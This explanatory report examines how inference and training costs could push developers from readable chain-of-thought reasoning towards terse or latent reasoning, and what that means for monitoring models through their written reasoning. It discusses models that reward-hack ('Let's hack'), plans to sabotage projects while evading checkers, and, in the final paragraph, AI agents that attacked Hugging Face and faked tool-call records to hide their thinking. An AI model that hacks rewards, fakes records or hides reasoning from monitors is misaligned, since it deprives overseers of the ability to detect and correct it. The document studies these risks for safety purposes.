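# Cost and latency pressures on written reasoning in language models

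## Why models reason in text and what could replace it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. A CoT can run from a line or two to many thousands of words. Developers adopted the practice because it makes models better at mathematics, programming and other problems that take several steps. It also turned out to help with safety, because a person or another model can read the steps and sometimes catch a model working towards something its developer would not accept. But the steps cost money and take time to write, and other methods can achieve some of the same performance gain with less text or none. A common worry in AI safety is that cost and delay will push developers towards those methods, and that the readable steps will be lost.

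### How a transformer produces a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, adds information about the token's position, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token's list draw on the lists of the tokens before it, and a small network then transforms each list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the top layer, an output step converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks one. Each run through all the layers, called a forward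 pass, yields one new token.

A layer can do many computations in parallel, but a step that needs another step's result has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers, which is fixed before training, therefore limits how many sequential steps a model can take in one pass. Suppose the task is to square a number, square the result, and so on for 100 rounds. As far as anyone knows, there is no general shortcut, so if each round takes one layer, a 60-layer model runs out of layers with 40 rounds left.

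Writing out intermediate results avoids this limit. The model emits a token that records the result so far. The token is added to the input, so the next forward pass can use that result from the bottom layer up. Later passes can also read hidden states from earlier passes, but that information only moves up through the layers, so the written token is the only way to carry information from the top layer back to the bottom.

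Li and colleagues prove that writing T steps raises the limit on a model's sequential computation from its depth to about T. They also trained small transformers on iterated squaring, composing permutations and evaluating logic circuits. Fairly shallow models succeeded when they wrote out steps, but models that didn't either failed or needed enormous depth. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds a good deal on sequential problems. So on a problem that really is sequential, cutting the written steps to a handful makes the model worse unless the computation is done somewhere else.

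### From prompts to reasoning models

People first got models to write chains of thought by using prompts such as "think step by step". Reasoning models learn to write them through reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, brought the method to wide attention. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that, with one attempt at each problem, o1 solved an average of 74% of the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. The company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. The accuracy of o1 kept rising as it spent longer thinking.

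The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model R1-Zero produced 16 attempts. The training program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer sat inside the required markers. It then made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that beat the group's average. The program did not score the content of the reasoning, but responses grew steadily longer and AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the response limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

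This recipe didn't penalize length or reward clarity. R1-Zero's text was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, and found that it slightly lowered performance. So one of the earliest reasoning models with a published recipe already had a small tradeoff between readability and performance, even without pressure to use fewer tokens.

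### One problem in three forms

Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. How many did he give away? Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, use this problem to compare ways of answering. A model can simply print "8", with no written reasoning (what it can solve like this is its no-CoT capability). With full written reasoning, it produces something like this:

> Jason started with 20 lollipops and had 12 left after giving some to Denny. He gave Denny 20 − 12 = 8 lollipops.

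Compressed reasoning is still text, but training or prompting has made it shorter or terser:

> 20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8

Xu and colleagues got models to reason tersely by asking them to keep each step to five words at most and showing them a few worked examples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4o's average response fell from 205 tokens to 44 and the average wait from 4.2 seconds to 1.0, while accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.1%. Accuracy was 53.3% when the model answered directly, without written reasoning. The terse style lost more accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.5% with terse reasoning, against 90.4% with full reasoning. Both models predate o1, so the experiment illustrates the trade-off between length and accuracy but is a weaker guide to its size in current systems.

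Latent reasoning does without the words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took the model's last hidden state and fed it straight back in as the next input, skipping the conversion into a token. Their method, Coconut, would treat the lollipop problem roughly as follows (this is an illustration, not a recorded output):

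> [list of numbers] → [list of numbers] → 8

Hao and colleagues argue that most tokens in a written chain make the sentences fluent and contribute little to the reasoning, yet the model uses nearly the same amount of computation on every token. A model that reasons in hidden states instead of text can also keep several possible next steps open, while a written chain tends to commit to one. A looped transformer gains extra steps by running some of its layers more than once before it emits a token. The concern with both approaches, for anyone reading the model's reasoning, is that they increase opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through readable text.

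Hiding reasoning text from users is different from compressing or replacing it. OpenAI withheld o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw text. The developer can still read the full chain under that policy, whereas compressed and latent reasoning change what there is to read, even for the developer.

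### Why the text became a safety tool

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, makes the best-known case for reading models' chains of thought. Part of its argument is that when only the final answer earns reward, training shapes the chain much as it shapes hidden states, through its contribution to the answer. The chain can therefore contain things that training would punish in the answer, such as an intention to cheat, and it often does. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its reasoning models would sometimes write "Let's hack" before subverting a task, and that a second model reading the chain could flag it.

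Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why such things appear in the text. The first is necessity. A hard enough task takes more sequential steps than a forward pass can hold, so the model has to do some of the working in its chain of thought, and a model that learned from human writing will by default use words in their ordinary senses. The second is propensity, since models tend to think out loud on easier tasks even when they don't need to. Propensity is a weaker basis for monitoring because training could remove it without making the model less capable, and they concede that nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on it.

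If an ordinary transformer carries out a deceptive plan with many dependent steps, such as sabotaging a project while evading the people who check it, some of its reasoning should appear in the text, although that part may look harmless. A simple lie may need no written reasoning. Each step that developers move from text into hidden states lengthens the plan a model could form without writing it down.

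Monitorability is how well an observer who reads the chain of thought can detect a specified property of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured it across 24 test environments. Reading the chain worked better than watching only actions and answers in almost every setting, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor. A small model that thinks for longer can come close to the capability of a large model that thinks briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax. The study trained each model only once and left waiting time out of the comparison. If the finding holds up, a developer could lose monitorability just by choosing the larger model and letting it write less, even without a new architecture or deliberate compression.

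Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile, and they list several ways to lose it:

- More reinforcement learning on final answers could let the text drift away from legible English.
- Rewards on the text itself could make it a less faithful record. A length penalty, which lowers the score of longer responses, could lead a model to skip important steps.
- Training the answers to look good could alter the chain indirectly, because the same parts of the model may produce both.
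- New architectures could remove the need to write at all.

Only some of the pressures on written reasoning have to do with cost. Written reasoning could drift under heavier training even if tokens were free, so a fall in monitorability is not by itself evidence of cost pressure. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports lower monitorability than in the preceding model but does not attribute the decline to cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does warn in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that "technical and commercial pressures" could end the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning.

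### The argument as a chain of five links

The claim that cost will make reasoning unreadable depends on a series of five claims all being true, and any one of them could be false even if the other four are true.

1. **Written reasoning is costly.** The model generates its tokens one after another, so a long chain takes up both computation and the user's time. This could stop mattering if tokens became cheap and fast enough.

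2. **Developers gain by cutting the cost.** That sounds obvious, but a company that charges by the token earns revenue from long chains, and customers may gladly pay for them when the answers improve. The o1 results gave developers a reason to sell more thinking.

3. **Cutting the text is among the best ways to do so.** Better chips or more efficient software might save more, with less risk to accuracy. In that case the pressure would be real and would land somewhere other than the chain of thought.

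4. **Methods that do it work at scale.** Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the base for their tests of latent search. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, see competitive incentives to remove the text bottleneck, yet they know of no confirmed case of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that uses a latent-reasoning architecture. Absence of confirmation is fairly weak evidence here, because developers guard the details of their architectures.

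5. **The result is harder to read.** The lollipop equation is shorter than the paragraph, and anyone who knows a little algebra can follow it just as well. Latent reasoning does remove the directly readable trace, but some of it may be recoverable. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes work in which probes, tools that look for specified information in hidden states, detected misaligned reasoning in a deliberately compromised Coconut-style model even when its output looked fine. Other researchers have translated hidden states back into intermediate steps, though only partially, and one of those methods is specific to mathematics.

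## What a reasoning token costs in money and time

Language models process a prompt much faster than they generate text. A prompt's tokens are all available at the start, so a chip can process them together. Each generated token depends on the one before it, so a 10,000-token chain of thought takes 10,000 forward passes, one after another. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that the speed of these passes is limited mainly by the chip's memory speed rather than its capacity for arithmetic.

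### Where the time goes

Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates the hardware demands of Llama-3-70B, an openly released model with 70 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 GB. To write one token for one user, the hardware has to read all 140 GB and perform about one arithmetic operation per byte. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. The chip reads 3.35 TB a second, so it could write at most 24 tokens a second even if the weights fitted on one chip.

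The weights don't fit on one chip, so providers split the model across several, and each chip reads only its share of the weights. But the chips then have to exchange results at every layer, and beyond a certain number of chips, the exchanges take more time than the split saves. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates that a version of this model with one-byte weights can generate at most about 190 tokens a second on H100s, however much the provider spends.

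Providers use most of the otherwise idle computing capacity by batching, or serving many users at once. The hardware reads the weights once and uses them to write one token for each user. Singh calculates that larger batches keep improving efficiency on an H100 up to about 295 users.

Batching doesn't help with the stored context, though. For every token it has read or written, the model keeps some intermediate results from each layer in a store called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In Llama-3-70B the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, so a 10,000-token chain adds 3.3 GB, and the model reads the whole cache for each further token. Every user has a separate cache, so with 43 users who have each accumulated 10,000 tokens, the hardware reads as much stored context as weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that memory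 speed limits this part of the work at any batch size.

As a result, the provider's cost rises faster than the length of the chain. If 100 users share Llama-3-70B and each gets a 10,000-token chain, each user's share of the weight reading is 14 TB, and reading the stored context adds another 16 TB, ignoring prompts. For a 4,000-token chain, the figures are 5.6 TB and 2.6 TB. Cutting the text by 60% therefore cuts memory traffic by 73%. The extra saving is smaller in models that store less context per token, such as DeepSeek-V2, which stores about a fifth as much, but their stored context still grows with every token.

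Longer chains also leave room for fewer users in each batch, because serving systems set memory aside for the length they expect, as *Gossamer* (2026) explains. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $20 per million output tokens when the context is short and $30 when it is long. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide describes a multi-turn setup that keeps reasoning from accumulating by discarding reasoning tokens between turns and carrying over only the inputs and answers.

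Coconut moves reasoning into hidden states by feeding the model's hidden state back in as its next input. Each hidden step still takes a full forward pass and adds an entry to the key-value cache, so the method saves time only if the model needs fewer steps than it would have needed tokens.

### The developer pays for long attempts too

In reinforcement learning, the developer pays for every attempt the model writes (16 per question for R1-Zero), and the updated model must write a new set for each round. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which writing the attempts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in a training step. In the paper's own smaller test, the share was 49%, or 58% with longer chains of thought. The share varies with the model, the task and the length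 of the attempts.

In the simplest setup, the longest attempt holds up the whole training step, because the update can't begin until every attempt has finished. Chips that finish early sit idle. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of writing typically takes 15 to 20 minutes with a 32-billion-parameter model. In *TAILROLL* (2026), a training step on competition mathematics took 976 seconds with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt and 3,135 seconds with about 16,000. A run can need hundreds or thousands of steps, so a tighter limit could shorten it by days.

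According to *DARTS* (2026), whether a developer loses anything by cutting long attempts depends on the question. On some questions, the wrong attempts run longer than the correct ones, and the model learns very little from the extra text. On others, such as complex proofs, the correct attempts are longer, and the short ones tend to fail because the model settles on an answer too early. The paper's method favours shorter attempts but is meant to preserve the useful long ones. Its purpose is to speed up training, so a developer could end up with a terser model even if no customer asked for one.

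### What one answer costs

In this hypothetical example, a hard question needs 10,000 reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer. Output tokens cost $20 per million, and the model generates a steady 80 tokens a second. The example leaves out the prompt and assumes that a 4,000-token chain would give an equally good answer, which is the doubtful assumption in practice.

| Case | Output tokens | Price | Time |
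|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 10,500 | $0.21 | 131 s |
| Shorter reasoning | 4,500 | $0.09 | 56 s |
| Full reasoning at twice the speed | 10,500 | $0.21 | 66 s |
| Shorter reasoning at twice the speed | 4,500 | $0.09 | 28 s |

The assumed price is realistic because it matches both the promotional short-context rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and the rate on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page. The assumed speed is a little high for a large model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measured 54 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5. It also measured a 31-second wait before the answer began, which is enough time for only about 1,700 reasoning tokens at that speed. The example is therefore closer to a hard problem than to an everyday question.

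For one question, the 75-second difference matters more than the twelve-cent difference. But both add up for agents, models that work through a task over many calls. Twenty calls in a row cost $4.20 and take 44 minutes with the full reasoning, compared with $1.80 and 19 minutes with the shorter version.

Doubling the speed saves most of the time that a shorter chain would, without cutting any text, but customers currently pay extra for it. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 5.5 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. At best, this would produce the full answer in 53 seconds for $0.42. The shorter chain takes about as long at standard speed and costs $0.09.

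These figures are all prices, and they are fairly weak evidence of what the provider spends. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol when the customer can wait for a batch job, $20 normally and $40 in fast mode. Some of that spread reflects differences in how efficiently the company can use its chips, and some probably reflects what customers will pay. Erdil estimated the hardware cost of running DeepSeek-V3 at $1.10 per million tokens, assuming a plausible speed and H100s rented at $2 an hour. At that rate, the long answer would cost slightly more than one cent to produce. Leading American developers don't publish the equivalent figure for their models, and their prices also have to cover research, training and idle capacity.

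### Who gains from a shorter chain

Whether a provider wants to shorten the reasoning depends on how it charges. Suppose the model in the example costs the provider $5 per million tokens to run. The long answer then costs it about five cents and the short one about two.

Under a flat monthly subscription, the provider earns the same however long its answers are, so each shortened answer saves it three cents. This gives it a strong interest in brevity, especially when customers run agents all day. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3*, flat rates worked when the users were people, because people read slowly, take breaks and go home. An agent keeps going until the task is done. Providers can also respond without shortening the text, by limiting use or changing how they charge. GitHub began moving its Copilot coding assistant to usage-based credits in June 2026, saying it could no longer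 treat a short question and an hours-long coding session as roughly the same.

Billing by the token reverses the incentive to shorten answers. The long answer earns $0.21 and leaves the seller about 16 cents after running costs, while the short one leaves about 7 cents, so a seller with spare chips makes less money by shortening. Customers also can't easily object, because the main developers charge for reasoning at the output rate without showing it. A billing explanation on OpenAI's community forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of 3,000 hidden reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, billed as about 3,300 tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* guide likewise described charging customers for the full reasoning rather than the summary they received. Customers can see the total on the bill but can't directly tell how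 much of it was padding.

Two things weaken the provider's interest in selling long chains. When chips are scarce, it can produce more than two short answers in the time one long one takes and sell them to different customers, so shortening the chains loses it little or no revenue. The provider also sets the price per token, so if it moved some of the reasoning into hidden states, it could charge more for each remaining token. A customer who cared only about the total bill would have no reason to object.

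More and more customers compare total bills. The price per token is a poor guide to what a task will cost, since models differ in how much they write and how often they retry. The Decoder compares relying on it to judging the cost of a drive by the price of fuel alone. Buyers can now look up the cost of a whole task, including reasoning, in comparisons such as Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*. At the same price per token, a model that needs 10,500 tokens for a task looks more than twice as expensive as a rival that needs 4,500.

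Anthropic advertises Opus 5.5 with an estimate that typical work costs 40% less than on Opus 5, citing both cheaper tokens and fewer tokens per task. So even a company that bills by the token has reason to make its models use fewer tokens if it expects that to win customers.

Customers can also shorten the reasoning themselves. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* guide describes five effort levels, from one that skips reasoning on simple tasks to one that sets no limit on it. On a benchmark of professional work, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the amount of output varied about eightfold across the levels of Claude Opus 5, with a large difference in quality. Offering these levels to impatient customers does fairly little harm to monitoring, because the model writes less when they ask it to and the developer can still offer long chains to everyone else.

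TechTalks' *Why LLMs should stop thinking out loud (and what comes after chain-of-thought)* argues that written reasoning is bankrupting corporate AI budgets and that models should reason in hidden states instead. It mentions reports that Uber used up a year's AI budget within months, but doesn't say how much of such spending goes on reasoning. The amount may be smaller than the article implies. Companies also pay for agents to reprocess earlier material repeatedly, and Anthropic describes those charges as a large share of the cost of long-running agent work. Shorter reasoning would leave most of those charges unchanged.

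Training is the clearest case of a direct incentive to shorten reasoning. The developer pays for every token, has no customer to pass the cost on to, and gets its next model sooner if the model's attempts are shorter. But the developer wants more learning for its money, so it gains nothing by cutting text that the model needs in order to learn.

### Cutting costs without cutting text

Developers have many ways to make the same text cheaper. Speculative decoding is probably the best example because, as Erdil explains, its rules can give exactly the same distribution of text as the large model would produce alone. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. It accepts each guess with a probability that depends on the probabilities both models assigned to that token. At the first rejection, it picks a replacement token and discards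 the remaining guesses. If the small model drafts five tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, a pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average. Erdil estimates that an optimal setup halves the time per token for Llama 3 70B.

Speculative decoding works because the chips have spare arithmetic capacity, so it helps less once large batches use up that capacity. It also weakens Hao and colleagues' objection that the filler in a written chain takes as much computation as the words that matter. A small model should guess predictable words most reliably, so speculative decoding ought to save the most time on the words that compression would remove.

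It helps in training as well. *Beat the long tail* (2025) reports cutting the time spent writing attempts by up to 50% with no loss of training accuracy, and the method in *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025) also preserves the original model's output distribution. Scheduling can also save time, as can skipping questions on which every attempt earns the same score, since the model learns nothing from them under the usual training method.

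Quantization stores the weights or the KV cache with fewer bits per number, so there is less data to read. Moving from 16 bits to 8 halves that data. Singh finds that quality falls faster below 4 bits with simple methods, although more careful methods can use fewer bits. Quantization may change the text slightly, but the text stays readable. Other methods drop old entries from the cache, which can cause sudden failures when a task depends on a dropped entry. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, counts one such method, Prefix Sliding, among the new techniques that can destroy some of a model's chain of thought. It keeps the prompt and the latest few thousand reasoning tokens and discards many of those in between. As he describes it, though, a developer could still save the text before the model drops it.

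Batching and caching offer less room for further savings. Providers already batch wherever they can, and caching mainly saves them from processing the same prompt twice. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input rate for cached text but gives no such discount on newly written reasoning. As input gets cheaper, reasoning makes up a larger share of the bill, which if anything makes it a more obvious place to cut.

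Faster chips reduce the time for every token, but the gains come slowly. Erdil compares three generations of Nvidia chips up to the H100 and estimates that each one raised speed by about 25% at a fixed cost per token. At that pace, it would take nearly four generations to save as much time as the shorter chain does in the example. Newer chips may do better, but Ma and Patterson point out that memory speed has grown far more slowly than arithmetic speed and that the price of fast memory rose between 2023 and 2025. Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem by keeping the whole model in very fast memory on the chip, but language models became too large for it and both companies had to add external memory.

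Nvidia has since licensed Groq's design, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects some customers to pay $1,000 per million tokens soon, as The Decoder reports. He sells the chips, so his forecast deserves some caution. If he is right, the long answer in the example would cost $10.50 and the short one $4.50, and the customers who care most about speed would also gain the most from shorter reasoning.

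Of these options, sending easy questions to a smaller model does the most for readable text. At OpenAI's prices, the long answer would cost slightly more than one cent on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is less than the short answer costs on Sol. The smaller model can therefore write at length and still save money if it gets the answer right, but it may cost more if it fails and has to start again. For questions it can answer, routing fits with OpenAI's finding that a small model thinking for longer is easier to monitor than a large one thinking briefly.

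These savings relieve the pressure to shorten reasoning for customers with fixed needs. Someone who is happy to wait a minute has little reason to risk a worse answer once the full chain arrives in 66 seconds, and a company whose bill has halved may stop looking for savings. Sellers still have a competitive reason to shorten the chain. Going from 10,000 tokens to 4,000 cuts the output by 57% at any speed and price, so a rival that combines a shorter chain with these savings still has the advantage, as the table's last line shows. Lower prices also encourage customers to use more tokens, which can push the total bill back up.

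Cheaper text delays the pressure to shorten reasoning and makes each individual shortening less valuable, but writing less still has an advantage. It makes sense for developers to use speculative decoding and better scheduling before the riskier step of compressing the reasoning, because both can save a great deal without affecting the answers or the monitoring.

### Protection against copying

Apart from the cost of tokens, developers have another commercial reason to keep reasoning out of sight, which is to make their models harder to distill. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, and a written chain of thought is particularly useful for this because it records the steps as well as the answer. The US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling leading models in this way. Kahn notes that a model that does some of its reasoning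 in hidden states can be harder to distill, but he presents efficiency as the main attraction of the looped design OpenAI used in GPT-6 Astra, at a time when business customers are complaining about their bills.

A developer can keep its model's reasoning private without a new architecture by withholding the text, as OpenAI did with o1. Anthropic shows customers a summary or nothing, and gives them an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back with their next request so that the model can continue from it. Latent reasoning would add protection only if the summaries revealed too much or someone obtained the raw text, and it would prevent the developer from reading the reasoning too.

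Withholding the raw reasoning text from customers adds to the cost pressure. They can't check an answer against the text or learn from it, so they notice the bill and the wait. If the developer later makes the hidden text terser, or replaces part of it with computation that nobody can read, customers will notice only that the service has become cheaper and faster.

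## What theory says about hidden computation

Latent reasoning saves money only if it does the same work in fewer steps or with less compute per step. People often argue that it would, because a token can hold so little information.

### How much a token can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits. A hidden state of 16,384 sixteen-bit numbers can hold about 262,000 bits, nearly 15,000 times as much. By this count, a written chain of 10,000 tokens holds at most 176,000 bits, less than a single hidden state. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls this a bottleneck because the model refines an idea through 100 or so layers, then has to compress it into a piece of a word before it can continue.

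Both figures are upper limits. A hidden state would carry its full 262,000 bits only if every possible combination of its numbers had a different effect on the layers that use it. In practice, many of the numbers vary together, and small changes in them often leave the output the same. Tokens also usually carry far less than their maximum. If a model gives the next word a probability of 90%, writing that word conveys only about 0.15 bits. The ratio of 15,000 therefore compares storage capacity and is a poor guide to how much more reasoning a hidden state would hold.

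Attention eases the bottleneck by letting later forward passes read the results that earlier passes left in the KV cache, which in Llama-3-70B holds about 0.33 MB, or 2.6 million bits, per token. But this hidden information can only move up through the layers. If a 100-layer model works something out at layer 40, later passes can use the hidden result only from layer 41 up, which leaves 60 layers to build on it. The bottleneck therefore limits the number of hidden steps that can follow one another much more than the amount of information the model can pass along.

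### Which problems need fewer hidden steps

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, break a problem into small steps and map which steps need the results of others. The problem's size is its total number of steps, and its depth is the longest sequence of steps that must happen in order. They prove that a written chain can solve the problem in a number of tokens proportional to its size, while latent reasoning can solve it in a number of iterations proportional to its depth. A written chain records steps one by one, but a hidden state can hold many intermediate results, so a model reasoning latently can work simultaneously on every step whose inputs are ready.

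Combining 64 permutations (reorderings of a set of objects) into one takes 63 combinations, but a model that combines neighbouring pairs in parallel reduces the 64 to 32, then 16, and finishes in six rounds. Repeated squaring can't be shortened this way, because 100 rounds have both a size and a depth of 100.

The small models that Xu and Sato trained behaved much as the theory predicts. On the permutation task, a looped transformer scored 0.8% with four loops and 100% with six, while the written chain needed 32 steps to reach 100%. On arithmetic expressions, four loops scored 99.4% and 64 written steps scored 82.5%. The written chain with 64 steps did better than eight loops on two other tasks. It scored 100% against 99.0% at finding whether two points in a network are connected, and 94.8% against 90.7% at computing the number of edits between two strings.

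Two other results also favour hidden steps. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi et al. (2025) prove that a looped model can simulate T written steps with T loops. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can determine whether two points in a network are connected. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can't do this in general if standard conjectures hold, and earlier work found that giving them a written chain that grows only logarithmically adds little to what they can solve.

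Written chains have an advantage over latent reasoning on some problems that call for randomness. A model picks each written token partly by chance, so it can run many random trials and estimate an answer from them. Xu and Sato prove that this lets a written chain approximate some counts that latent reasoning can't, such as the number of solutions to certain problems, provided that randomness helps with such counting. In their tests, the written chain also sampled the valid colourings of a network fairly evenly, while the looped model concentrated on a smaller set. Their proof assumes that hidden steps are deterministic, so adding noise to those steps could probably narrow the gap.

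These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. They also allow a separate model for each input length, and the proposed latent model grows with the problem, while the one that writes its steps doesn't have to. In the experiments, Xu and Sato used looped models because Coconut was harder to train. All the models learned narrow tasks, and the ones that wrote their steps learned from worked solutions.

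Xu and Sato count one loop as equivalent to one written step because the two take a similar amount of time, even though each loop recomputes the whole sequence. This comparison depends on the hardware having spare arithmetic capacity. A provider that has already filled that capacity by batching users together would have to pay for the extra computation, so a faster answer could still cost more.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

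In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to measure how much hidden sequential work a model can do. They treat the model as a circuit, a network of simple operations that each take at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the circuit can add pairs of numbers in parallel.

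A model's depth is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. The size limit rules out a giant table that lists the answer to every possible input. The opaque serial depth is the longest path between points that people can read, such as the written tokens. Finding the shallowest such circuit is impractical for a large model, so researchers build one they can analyse and report its depth as an upper bound.

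The choice of architecture affects this depth far more than the length of the text does:

| Design | What opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The number of layers, and slowly with context length |
| Recurrent links from each token to the next | Layers plus tokens |
| Latent reasoning in the style of Coconut | Layers multiplied by latent steps |
| Lasting memory made of hidden states | No limit set by the model's size |

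The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) gives a more specific rule. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as prose or code. The developer also must not have added outputs without such a meaning or changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. Finally, training must not adjust the tokens as if they were continuous hidden values.

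Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, but it doesn't account for compressed reasoning. The measured depth would not rise if a harsh length penalty made the text unreadable, or if the model were trained to do in one forward pass what it used to write out in several steps. Developers therefore still need to test monitorability directly when the measured depth is low.

The rule does cover one way of disguising latent reasoning, in which a developer could convert each hidden state into a long passage of text and then back. If the text preserved the hidden state almost perfectly, it would just be another way of storing that state, however normal the words looked. Sheffield and colleagues count such a system as opaque.

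For an ordinary transformer, they estimate the depth as follows, with ⌈ ⌉ meaning that the number is rounded up:

> depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The first term comes from four large sums in each layer, two in the attention operation and two in the small network after it. The second comes from adding up information across the context. The 17 covers smaller operations and applies to a typical layer shape.

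In a model with 100 layers, a hidden size of 16,384 (2¹⁴) and a context of 2²⁰ (about a million) tokens, each layer has a depth of 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93, so the whole model has a depth of 9,300. Writing more tokens within that context doesn't increase this depth, because each token ends one hidden path and starts another. If the model instead takes ten latent steps in a row, the hidden path runs through ten forward passes and has a depth of 93,000.

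Making an ordinary model bigger has a much smaller effect. Doubling the hidden size in this example adds only 400. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth would grow by about 22% a year if developers kept scaling ordinary transformers at the historical rate. At that pace, depth would take more than 11 years to increase tenfold.

Looping all the layers twice doubles the depth, but the depth stays within that limit only if early loops can't read what later loops stored for previous tokens. Some proposed designs share one cache between loops, which lets hidden results return to an earlier layer at the next token. The depth then grows with the number of tokens, much as it does in a recurrent network.

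Layers, serial operations and circuit depth are different units, and people often quote them without saying which they mean. Fabien Roger uses 100,000 serial operations as a dividing line in a forecast. He counts about 400 for GPT-3, which has 96 layers, or about four per layer. At that rate, ten latent steps in the example model would take roughly 4,000 serial operations. The circuit depth of 93,000 can't be compared with his dividing line, even though the numbers are close, because it is in a different unit.

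Circuit depths calculated by different methods may not be comparable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 4,490 for Google's small Gemma 3 1B model, while Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 because they let each operation do more. The ratio of two models' depths is more informative than either depth alone, as long as the same method produced both.

### Irving's objection

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that limits on depth offer much protection. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), a post on the looped design reported for GPT-6 Astra, quotes his argument. Irving asked experts in circuit complexity, and they have so far agreed that a limit has to be "very low" to be of much use. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound", and the post's author takes him to mean hundreds of layers.

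The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and a 100-layer model with a million-token context has five times that many layers. Results about logarithmic depth therefore rule out little for a model of this size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that some planning problems probably can't be solved at such low depth, but that is also a claim about what happens as problems grow. A developer can't use it to determine whether a particular plan to deceive would fit into 100 layers.

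Small increases in depth may also matter more than they appear to. The post cites experiments on the length of tasks that models can complete without written reasoning at a 50% success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. Among openly released models, those with about 1.3 times as many layers could complete tasks twice as long. If the relationship held, doubling the layers would multiply task length by about six. The post's author took part in this work and warns that other differences between the models may have affected the estimate. Extra loops should help less than extra layers because they reuse the same weights.

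An AI agent may need to hide only part of a plan. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, some of them faked tool calls, the records of actions such as running a program. An agent that worked out how to do this without writing the idea down could then use the fake records to hide more of its thinking. The post's author guesses that a model twice as deep as GPT-4 could not devise a robust way to do this, but that one ten or twenty times as deep might.

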